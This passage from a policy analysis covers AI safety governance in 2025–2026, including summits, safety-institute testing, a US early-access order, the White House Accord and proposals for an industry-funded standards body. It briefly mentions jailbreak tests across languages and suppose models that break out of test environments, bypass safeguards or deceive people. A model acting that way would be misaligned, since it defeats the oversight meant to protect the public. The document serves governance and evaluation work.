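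At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made two further voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills, and would improve their testing in different languages and cultural settings. Both are sensible subjects for pre-competitive work, because usage statistics and better tests in Hindi benefit many companies. Neither commitment requires a company to set a threshold or hold back a model.

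The change also reflects the wider range of countries invited. Countries that don't build frontier models have more to gain from a model that works safely in their own languages than from a threshold for an American laboratory, and India was well placed to raise this. A forum run by six American companies would have had less reason to put safety in other languages at the top of the agenda.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they carry out a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 governments agreed the code in October 2023, and it is known as the Hiroshima code after the city that hosted their summit that year. Its 11 actions include testing models for risks, reporting on their limits, investing in security and helping users to identify AI-generated content. Companies have been able to complete the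 questionnaire since February 2025.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare companies without matching up documents organised in different ways, and can spot vague answers more easily. However, the companies write the answers themselves and the OECD doesn't audit them. The scheme is a good way to find out what companies say is normal practice, but a government would have to test or inspect them to know whether they follow it.

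### How safety institutes develop shared methods

A safety institute can give companies a test that works, which is more useful than another pledge. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" but accurately describes the members' joint work.

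In one exercise, led by Singapore, institutes from nine members (all the founders except the United States) tested whether a model's safeguards hold up in different languages. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Another AI model and human reviewers both judged whether the replies were acceptable.

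The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a company that tested only in English could miss a weakness. The automatic judge's reliability also varied when the testers compared it with the human reviewers. This variation in the judge matters more for shared method, because developers use automatic judges to grade far more replies than people could read. If the judge makes mistakes in Telugu, a larger test in Telugu will not correct them.

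The institutes concluded that translators need to adapt a prompt to its setting, since a literal translation may not match anything a local criminal would ask. They also found that testers should try to break the instructions they give to the automatic judge before relying on it, and that human reviewers need clearer rules for borderline replies. Any developer can adopt these practices without revealing commercial secrets, and governments could write them into their own rules.

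The exercise could have been more ambitious. It used open-weight models, which are convenient because every institute can run the same copy, but they are not usually the most capable models. Because the testers did not need a company's cooperation, they did not find out how much a company would allow. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model still depends on an agreement with its developer, unless the law gives it a right of access.

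In the United States, this work belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests models and makes voluntary agreements with developers. NIST also set up a consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, non-profits and companies that use AI. Members sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise to guidelines and test methods.

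Unlike the Forum, the consortium is open to organisations that don't build frontier models, such as university laboratories and banks, and a bank knows which failures would matter to its customers. But a group of more than 200 organisations is a poor place to discuss a jailbreak that still works. NIST can have CAISI test a model in confidence while the consortium discusses the method openly. The Forum tries to do something similar with its private exchange and public reports, but the companies decide what information from the exchange is published.

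### Early access under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gives the security agencies a larger role. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to design a voluntary framework for companies to show the government powerful models early. It applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model's dangerous knowledge of biological viruses would not bring it under the order.

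Suppose that company A is developing a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. A can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified process for measuring hacking abilities. If the model is covered, A can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before A plans to release it to other trusted partners. A and the government choose those partners together. One might be an electricity company, which could use the model to repair its own systems before attackers have a model as good.

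The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no waiting period before the public release. They are also a maximum, so a company could offer a week. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final number looks like a compromise between the security agencies and the companies, and does not appear to be based on a calculation of how long a good test takes.

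Some officials had compared the planned framework to "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order rule this out. The order says nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, and it attaches no consequence to a bad test result. If the NSA found that A's model could break into hospitals, officials could warn A and perhaps its partners, but the order would not let them stop the release.

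In the example with two developers, the order can increase *c*, the benefit of being careful. Company A gets expert testing, and its partners fix some of the holes its model would otherwise expose. Company B can still skip the process and release sooner. Federal contracts may also create some pressure, since Tucker reported that technology companies were proposing ideas to keep theirs.

The order also creates a public counterpart to the Forum's information-sharing agreement. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. The order also calls for wider access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.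 These organisations would not qualify for the Forum, although they may be the first to suffer from AI-assisted attacks.

The secrecy is harder to defend. Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

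Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a developer or an attacker who knew the questions could prepare for them. A start date or a list of participating companies seems much less likely to help an attacker. A voter trying to judge the framework in September 2026 knew about as much as an outsider knows about the Forum's private channel. The difference is that Congress can demand a briefing and a later president can publish the document, although the order requires neither.

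The choice of agency also affects whether a test becomes a shared method. NIST usually publishes documents that anyone can read, while the NSA often restricts its documents to a few readers. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce consults through the director of NIST, a role that BGR notes the May draft did not give the secretary. If NIST can turn some lessons from classified tests into public guidance, the order may improve practice well beyond the companies that volunteer.

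### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean a machine cleverer than people.

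The document calls for each company to adopt "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In the first layer, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models don't break into computer systems. In the second, a separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. In the third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three groups and oversees the fixes.

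This is close to how banks and other large companies organise their audits. It addresses who inside a company checks whether staff follow the published policy, a question the Seoul commitments mostly left to the companies. But it leaves out the most important part of the Seoul pledge.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Each company sets levels of intolerable risk | None |
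| **If safeguards fail** | Do not develop or release the model | Fix the problem |
| **Outside checks** | Consider results from outside evaluators, as appropriate | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator |
| **Checks inside the company** | Assign responsibility and resources | A separate checking team and an independent board committee |
| **What the public sees** | A published safety framework, with exceptions for secrets | None of the four layers requires publication |

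A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still release a model that its own Seoul threshold required it to hold back. The two documents would work better together, because an auditor could check a company's conduct against its published thresholds, and the board committee would hear if staff had ignored them. Four of the accord's six signatories signed the Seoul pledge when it opened, as did xAI, and Nvidia joined later, so all six could ask their auditors to make this check.

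Supporters valued the agreement for showing that rivals could accept common duties without a new law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. The president's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious, calling the agreement only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words.

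Critics focused on enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Wheeler's *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is the more serious, because a penalty would achieve little if a company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor to examine one minor control.

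Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked and Trump opposes federal legislation. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could start from the four layers, but it would have to decide what an auditor must examine and who may read the findings.

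The accord also shows that a government can sign an agreement without continuing to host the work that follows. The companies promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, but the reported terms don't give any agency the right to call those meetings, set their agenda or attend them. The White House provided the occasion and the publicity, while the companies kept most of the control over this kind of cooperation. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

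### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI. Its effect on developers depends on what each government later asks of the companies under its control.

In the same month, King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. They published the result on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds private conferences on international affairs, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it arranged the confidential discussions through which the text developed.

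Accounts of who wrote the ten principles differ slightly. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says Ditchley drafted them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes them as developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Both accounts can be true if Ditchley wrote the text and the companies commented on it, but then readers can't tell which sentences the companies asked for or removed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, whereas Ditchley refers to participants who contributed.

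The principles state that AI should serve people and the environment, developers should be prudent at the frontier, humans should remain accountable, and AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. Ditchley says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. They don't give companies a threshold to publish or a test to run. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage and testing and monitoring systems as they change.

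Ditchley's director credited the King's "unique convening power" for bringing the group together, probably rightly. A monarch has no AI company to protect and no election to win, so rivals can accept his invitation without appearing to take sides. But the King has no testing laboratory, can't make rules and can't be voted out, so the Dumfries House process lacked most of the usual advantages of a public host.

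### When governments change their priorities

A company that builds its safety work around a public host risks the host losing interest. The summits moved from safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with consortium members and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

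These changes affected rules as well as names. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. A company that had organised its reporting around the order no longer had that reason to report. The Forum's information-sharing agreement, signed two months later, did not depend on who was president.

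However, much of the technical work survived. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its name change, and the international network continued its joint tests. The June 2026 order is stronger evidence for governments as hosts, because it shows that they can change their priorities back when the danger becomes clear, although they may do so later than a specialist would like. The administration had promised not to stifle AI with burdensome rules, but it set up early government access to powerful models, apparently because their hacking abilities had become difficult to ignore.

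Company-run forums are vulnerable too, because their members can cut a budget or drop an unwelcome subject without explaining it to anyone. When a government does this, voters and journalists can see at least some of the change, as they did with NIST's agreement. Spreading the work among several countries also protects it, because a test that ten institutes have learned to run is hard for any one government to abolish. The early-access framework lacks this protection, since a later president acting alone could revoke the order.

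### The absence of China

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, especially among those anyone can download. An agreement that leaves them out can make American models safer, but it may also give American companies a reason to rush, for fear of falling behind rivals that made no promise. China is not a member of the international network, and no Chinese company signed the White House Accord.

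China has taken part in some of these agreements. It signed the Bletchley Park declaration alongside the United States and Britain, and it signed the Paris declaration, which those two countries refused to sign. The Chinese company Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments. Eight months later, in January 2025, the US government added Zhipu to a list of companies to which American firms may not export controlled technology without a licence. A public host can bring in a Chinese company that its competitors would never admit to a group of their own, but the same governments may be treating that company as a threat.

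How much the participants can cooperate depends on what they would have to share. The NSA will not show Chinese officials how it measures hacking abilities, and it would be unwise to give a foreign rival a jailbreak that still works. Sharing a method for checking an automatic judge in Mandarin carries much less risk, and a Chinese developer can use the network's published lessons without joining it. Countries that don't trust each other can also exchange promises to publish thresholds, because each can read what the other's companies have published.

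Private meetings can help prepare for official talks. Ditchley says that it and Berkeley held a discussion with Chinese participants and leading AI researchers before the Bletchley Park summit. The United Nations offers a more permanent setting. In August 2025 its General Assembly, to which China and the United States both belong, created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Although neither can inspect a model, they can establish which dangers both countries recognise. It would be difficult to agree on a common test without knowing that.

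## The case for an industry-funded standards body

A government can test AI models without a commercial interest in the results, but it has trouble hiring people who know how. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argued in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that expertise has moved increasingly into private companies, which pay more. Nguyen had seen the problem firsthand as chief AI officer of the NSA, and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST. The companies have the staff and the money, but customers and voters have little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product. Supporters of an industry-funded body therefore want the companies to fund a permanent organisation, with its own employees, that sets the tests.

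Testing is expensive partly because rare failures are hard to find. If a model tries to break out of its test environment in one of every 100 test runs, a tester who does 50 independent runs has about a 60% chance of never seeing it happen. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs, and a single run of a long hacking task may occupy costly chips for hours. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million would pay for little of this testing.

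Sharing the cost also avoids duplicate work. If a good biology test costs $6 million to build, three companies that each build their own spend $18 million in total, and nobody can compare their results. If they share one test, each pays $2 million and the results are comparable. In the example with two developers, this saving is part of *c*.

A standards body with a permanent staff can also keep its test questions secret from every developer, so that none can train a model on them, even by accident. Rivals that write tests for each other can't easily do this, because each knows the questions it wrote. A government laboratory could, but only if it could afford the staff and keep its budget when the administration changed.

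### How FINRA regulates brokers

The usual model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private, industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. FINRA's regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which "essentially farms out oversight to Finra", according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

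FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, in practice FINRA. A firm that dislikes the rules can't resign and keep doing the same business. Members pay fees based on their revenue, the number of people they register and the volume they trade, and FINRA also collects fines.

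FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors. Firms of different sizes elect some of the industry governors, which prevents the largest firms from taking every industry seat. The SEC inspects FINRA and can block its proposed rules, which FINRA must file with the SEC for public comment.

If FINRA's examiners suspect a broker of trading in customers' accounts just to earn commissions, they can demand the firm's records, and the firm must hand them over. If the evidence is good, enforcement staff file a complaint and a hearing panel decides the case. The panel can fine the broker, suspend him or bar him from the industry. He can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, a government agency, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

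The AI companies could copy FINRA's fees and board on their own. But only Congress could make membership compulsory, and only a public regulator could veto the body's rules and hear appeals against its decisions.

### What Demis Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposes a US standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that he wanted a majority-independent board with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped to have the body working before the end of the year.

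The new body would first choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. If a company's new model scored above the thresholds, the model would count as "Frontier-class" and the company would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would then encourage the company to publish technical details of its models, protect its computers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. This would apply whatever the model's country of origin, and whether or not anyone can download it. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

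At first, an AI company could choose whether to submit its model for testing, and would submit it up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields. On national security matters, they would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. They would also check whether the model tries to bypass its safeguards or deceive people, and whether a human can read its written reasoning. If someone found a critical flaw after release, the company would work with the standards body to fix it.

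The body would revise its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace those that had become too easy. The frontier developers would help write the early versions. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the developers.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This step is the most important because a developer that skips a voluntary review loses little beyond the prestige that Hassabis, according to Axios, expected frontier status to carry. Requiring a pass would make *f*, the penalty for rushing in the two-developer example, too large for any company to ignore.

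Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis doesn't say who would make that decision or on what evidence, and this part of the proposal is also the most likely to raise concerns under competition law.

The exemption also has a weakness, because Hassabis wants the body to keep updating the benchmarks as models improve. Suppose the threshold on a hacking benchmark is 70 this year and rises to 85 next year, because the best models by then score 90. A new model that scores 75 would be exempt, although it would not have been a year earlier. Defenders may have caught up by then, but hospitals and small utilities often take longer than a year. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months today's hacking abilities, and worse biological ones, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. Adding a fixed danger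 threshold to the moving one would cover those models.

The review is also tied to release, so a developer could use a powerful model inside the company for months before any outsider tested it.

### How the federal version stalled

The plan was well timed, coming just after a bad month for both the companies and the government. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company then negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Claims Journal reported that both companies thought officials had overreacted. A standing body with published tests would at least have let them know what to expect.

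Industry leaders who seldom agree praised the proposal, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. But leaders differed on the kind of body they wanted, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared three schemes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from its first day. Altman preferred a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. Hassabis's version was the lightest at the start, and perhaps for that reason the easiest for the administration to consider.

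Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the idea. Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously and said the plan could change. One said Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how to pay for the body, which tests it would use or what the SEC would do. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it understands brokers, but it has no comparable experience of judging whether a biology test for an AI model is any good, so its role is hard to settle.

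The draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, who cited The Information. Opposition from other technology companies seems to have played a part. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) states that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The fullest open summary of The Information's reporting, 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the same article, which again relies on unnamed sources, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

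### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been going on for several weeks.

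Nearly everything else outsiders know about the plan comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The authority would reportedly support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into standards specific enough to check. For example, if a company has promised "appropriate" outside testing, a standard could specify how many days the testers must have, whether they test the model with its safeguards switched off, and what the company must publish afterwards.

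The authority would also set the qualifications for independent auditors. These qualifications matter more now that all three companies have promised, in the White House Accord, to work with an independent auditor. The accord may still bring some public supervision, since Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

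The names under discussion suggest that the companies want credibility with both parties. The reported candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says the companies have reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. But 李 notes that nobody had contacted some of the candidates, and that others may no longer be under consideration.

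Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano both know the subject well and could serve as scientific advisers. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both would have conflicts of interest, since METR might want the authority's approval as an auditor and Christiano has a duty to an organisation tied to one of the companies. Any body of this kind may find few qualified people without such ties.

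The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up, and others wanted to add to CAISI's tests. If the authority and CAISI both test the same model, a company might receive two different verdicts, and it is unclear from the reports which would count.

Membership was also unsettled. The authority would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be covered in the first round, although they might be later if their models became capable enough. A person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. That warning is fair, but the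 Forum has never claimed the power to certify auditors, and a body that actually used such a power would be doing something new.

As far as public reports show, the authority was still only a plan in early December 2026, with no known charter or chief executive. The most detailed reports on it were still those from late September. The companies' target was early 2027, so this doesn't show that the project had failed.

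### The two versions compared

Both versions take FINRA as their model, but they borrow different parts of it.

| | FINRA | Federal version, as Hassabis proposed it | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Members' fees and fines | Mostly industry | No details |
| **Board** | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Independent majority, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Candidates for senior posts, but no reported rule on the balance |
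| **Access** | Members must hand over records | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release; later compulsory | Support for outside tests before release; undecided whether it runs its own |
| **Enforcement** | Fines, suspensions and bans | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not set out |
| **Appeal** | Internal council, then the SEC, then a court | Not mentioned | None reported |

The one clear advantage of the Standards Authority is that three companies can create it without Congress or the White House. They could also bind themselves by contract, for example by agreeing to pay a penalty for hiding an incident. But they couldn't bind a company that stayed out. If Meta or a Chinese developer ignored the standards, the authority could do little beyond saying so in public.

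The lack of an appeals process matters because automatic graders make mistakes, as OpenAI found when it tested Anthropic's models, and a wrongly failed model could cost its developer months of sales. The developer's rivals would benefit most, and they might be funding the body that failed the model. A broker who thinks FINRA has ruled wrongly can ask the SEC to overrule it. Under either AI plan, as described so far, a developer's only recourse might be a court.

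### Five design problems

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but they raise five difficulties that any design has to solve. They wrote nine days after Hassabis's essay, when a federal version still looked possible. The difficulties apply at least as strongly to the private version that followed.

The most familiar concern is independence. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers, who paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers could look for a more generous agency. Developers couldn't do that if one body tested them all, but they could if the Standards Authority certified several auditors and let each company choose and pay its own. The public majority that Hassabis wants on the board helps if there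 is a single tester, but does little if companies choose their auditors. Even FINRA's public majority worries some observers, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time and shift the board's priorities.

A body that tests AI models will soon produce a finding that is sensitive for national security, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. FINRA's examinations have never produced one, so FINRA offers no guidance on how to handle it. The body would also be a prime target for spies, because it would have early access to every leading developer's models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. Hassabis's plan has room for this, since federal agencies and national laboratories would take part. The Standards Authority would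 need a government sponsor to handle classified material, and nobody has reported one.

The body may also lack legitimacy. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores privacy, jobs and inequality. The Standards Authority's reported functions don't cover these subjects. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and some money for testing effects on people's rights. Hassabis hopes that international standards will grow out of the American one, which leaves the allies to join after others have made the main decisions.

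Outside testers now see a model only when its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, so a company can decline the next time. The suggested remedy is a single agreement that commits the company to provide both money and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. This would close the gap that Hassabis leaves by tying review to release. The companies could write such a contract for the Standards Authority now, and whether they do will be a good test of their intentions. To keep skilled staff, Nguyen and colleagues would add stable careers, rules on conflicts of interest, and scholarships in return for service, so that an evaluator's job is more than preparation for a better-paid one at a developer.

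Measurement may be the hardest of the five, because better governance can't fix it. Models outgrow tests, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate describes a model only as it was when tested. If a model passes on 1 March and its developer gives it a new tool for controlling other computers on 1 April, the March result may no longer hold. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter, which would help with models that outgrow the tests but not with models that change after passing them. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a company's process and its continuous monitoring, and would state openly that early results are provisional. That would make the compulsory stage more difficult, because a regulator that bans a model on a provisional result should expect the company to challenge the ban.

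### Who should pay for which part

As their main remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three functions, each with its own organisations and funding. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Evaluation is the testing itself.

In a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, the specification would define how much help to a novice is too much. The infrastructure would include the secure computers, the software that questions the model and the system that records its answers. The evaluators would run the test and sign the result. Under the proposal, AI companies could not fund the specification but would pay for the infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds benchmarks. For evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution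 such as RAND, which has long done classified research, with one such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights.

This division answers much of the case for industry funding while still using the companies' money. Writing a specification takes experts and time but few chips, so foundations or a government could probably afford it. The companies' money does the most good, and gives them the least influence, when it pays for the expensive equipment. They would still have some influence through the software's settings. If the software allows a model one hour to find a flaw when an attacker would give it a week, the model will look safer than it is, so the specification has to fix such settings too. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open who would pay the evaluators, whose staff and computing could be expensive.

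Hassabis's proposal only partly applies the remedy. One body would set the thresholds, write the tests and judge the results, mostly with industry money. Federal oversight, the board's independent majority and outside auditors would limit the companies' influence, but if the board failed, all three functions would fail with it.

The Standards Authority could do better than Hassabis's plan on evaluation if it left the testing to CAISI and independent auditors, as some of the options under discussion would allow. It does worse on specifications, because three developers would create the body that decides what their promises mean and who is qualified to check them. This is the work that Nguyen and colleagues least want the companies to fund. The developers could fix this without a new law by paying for the shared equipment and asking NIST, or another body they don't fund, to write the definitions.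 Nguyen and colleagues think industry can fund and staff most of what is missing but can't supply its own neutral convener.

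## The case against letting the industry write its own standards

Nguyen and colleagues would still let AI companies pay for much of the testing. Some other critics don't want the companies to write safety standards at all, and others would accept it only under a public regulator. Their reasons differ. Specialists in financial regulation point to the record of self-regulation in finance, while opponents of monopoly expect the largest developers to use safety to protect their position. Small firms and developers of open models fear rules that only a rich company with a closed model could meet. A remedy for one complaint may not address another. Heavier fines for breaking the rules, for example, don't help a start-up that can't afford to follow them.

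### The record of self-regulation in finance

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, draws on financial crises in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation "but never the entire thing". He agrees that AI needs more regulation, but worries that policymakers will lock in rules that favour today's leading companies and their investors over the public.

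This leaves the industry a narrow role. In AI, for example, company engineers might work out how many attempts a tester should get to break a model's safeguards, since they probably know this best. Congress would still decide which companies must take the test, and a public agency would decide what happens to a model that fails. The planned Standards Authority would operate without such a framework, so it is close to what Steele opposes.

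The 2008 financial crisis is the best-known case against trusting an industry's own controls. Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation* recalls that financial institutions assured regulators they were managing complex products such as credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay. Few outsiders could check those assurances. But each institution was vouching for its own controls, so the crisis is more relevant to safety frameworks, in which each AI company sets its own thresholds, than to a body that sets one standard for all of them.

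FINRA, the US brokers' regulator on which both AI plans draw, is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over ordinary investors. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it may be inclined to find bad brokers.

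Brad Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he used to run enforcement at FINRA. He said the fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules. If following a rule costs a broker $20 million a year, and breaking it brings a $5 million fine every two years, breaking it saves $17.5 million a year. In the two-developer example, *f*, the penalty for rushing, would be above zero but too small to change anyone's choice.

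The SEC supervised FINRA throughout all this, and its control has grown over time. The Cato Institute (2026) says the commission has moved "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Although Cato is libertarian, it thinks some of the added control was justified, because bodies like FINRA have so much power over their members. On this evidence, an industry body with real powers needs close public supervision.

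Other critics think FINRA has too much power. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing such bodies, which said they were private organisations using powers that belong to government and called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Both complaints could be right if a regulator is lenient with the firms that dominate it and strict with the rest. A year later, though, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that the model might suit AI, because the technology changes faster than federal agencies can write rules.

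### The argument from monopoly power

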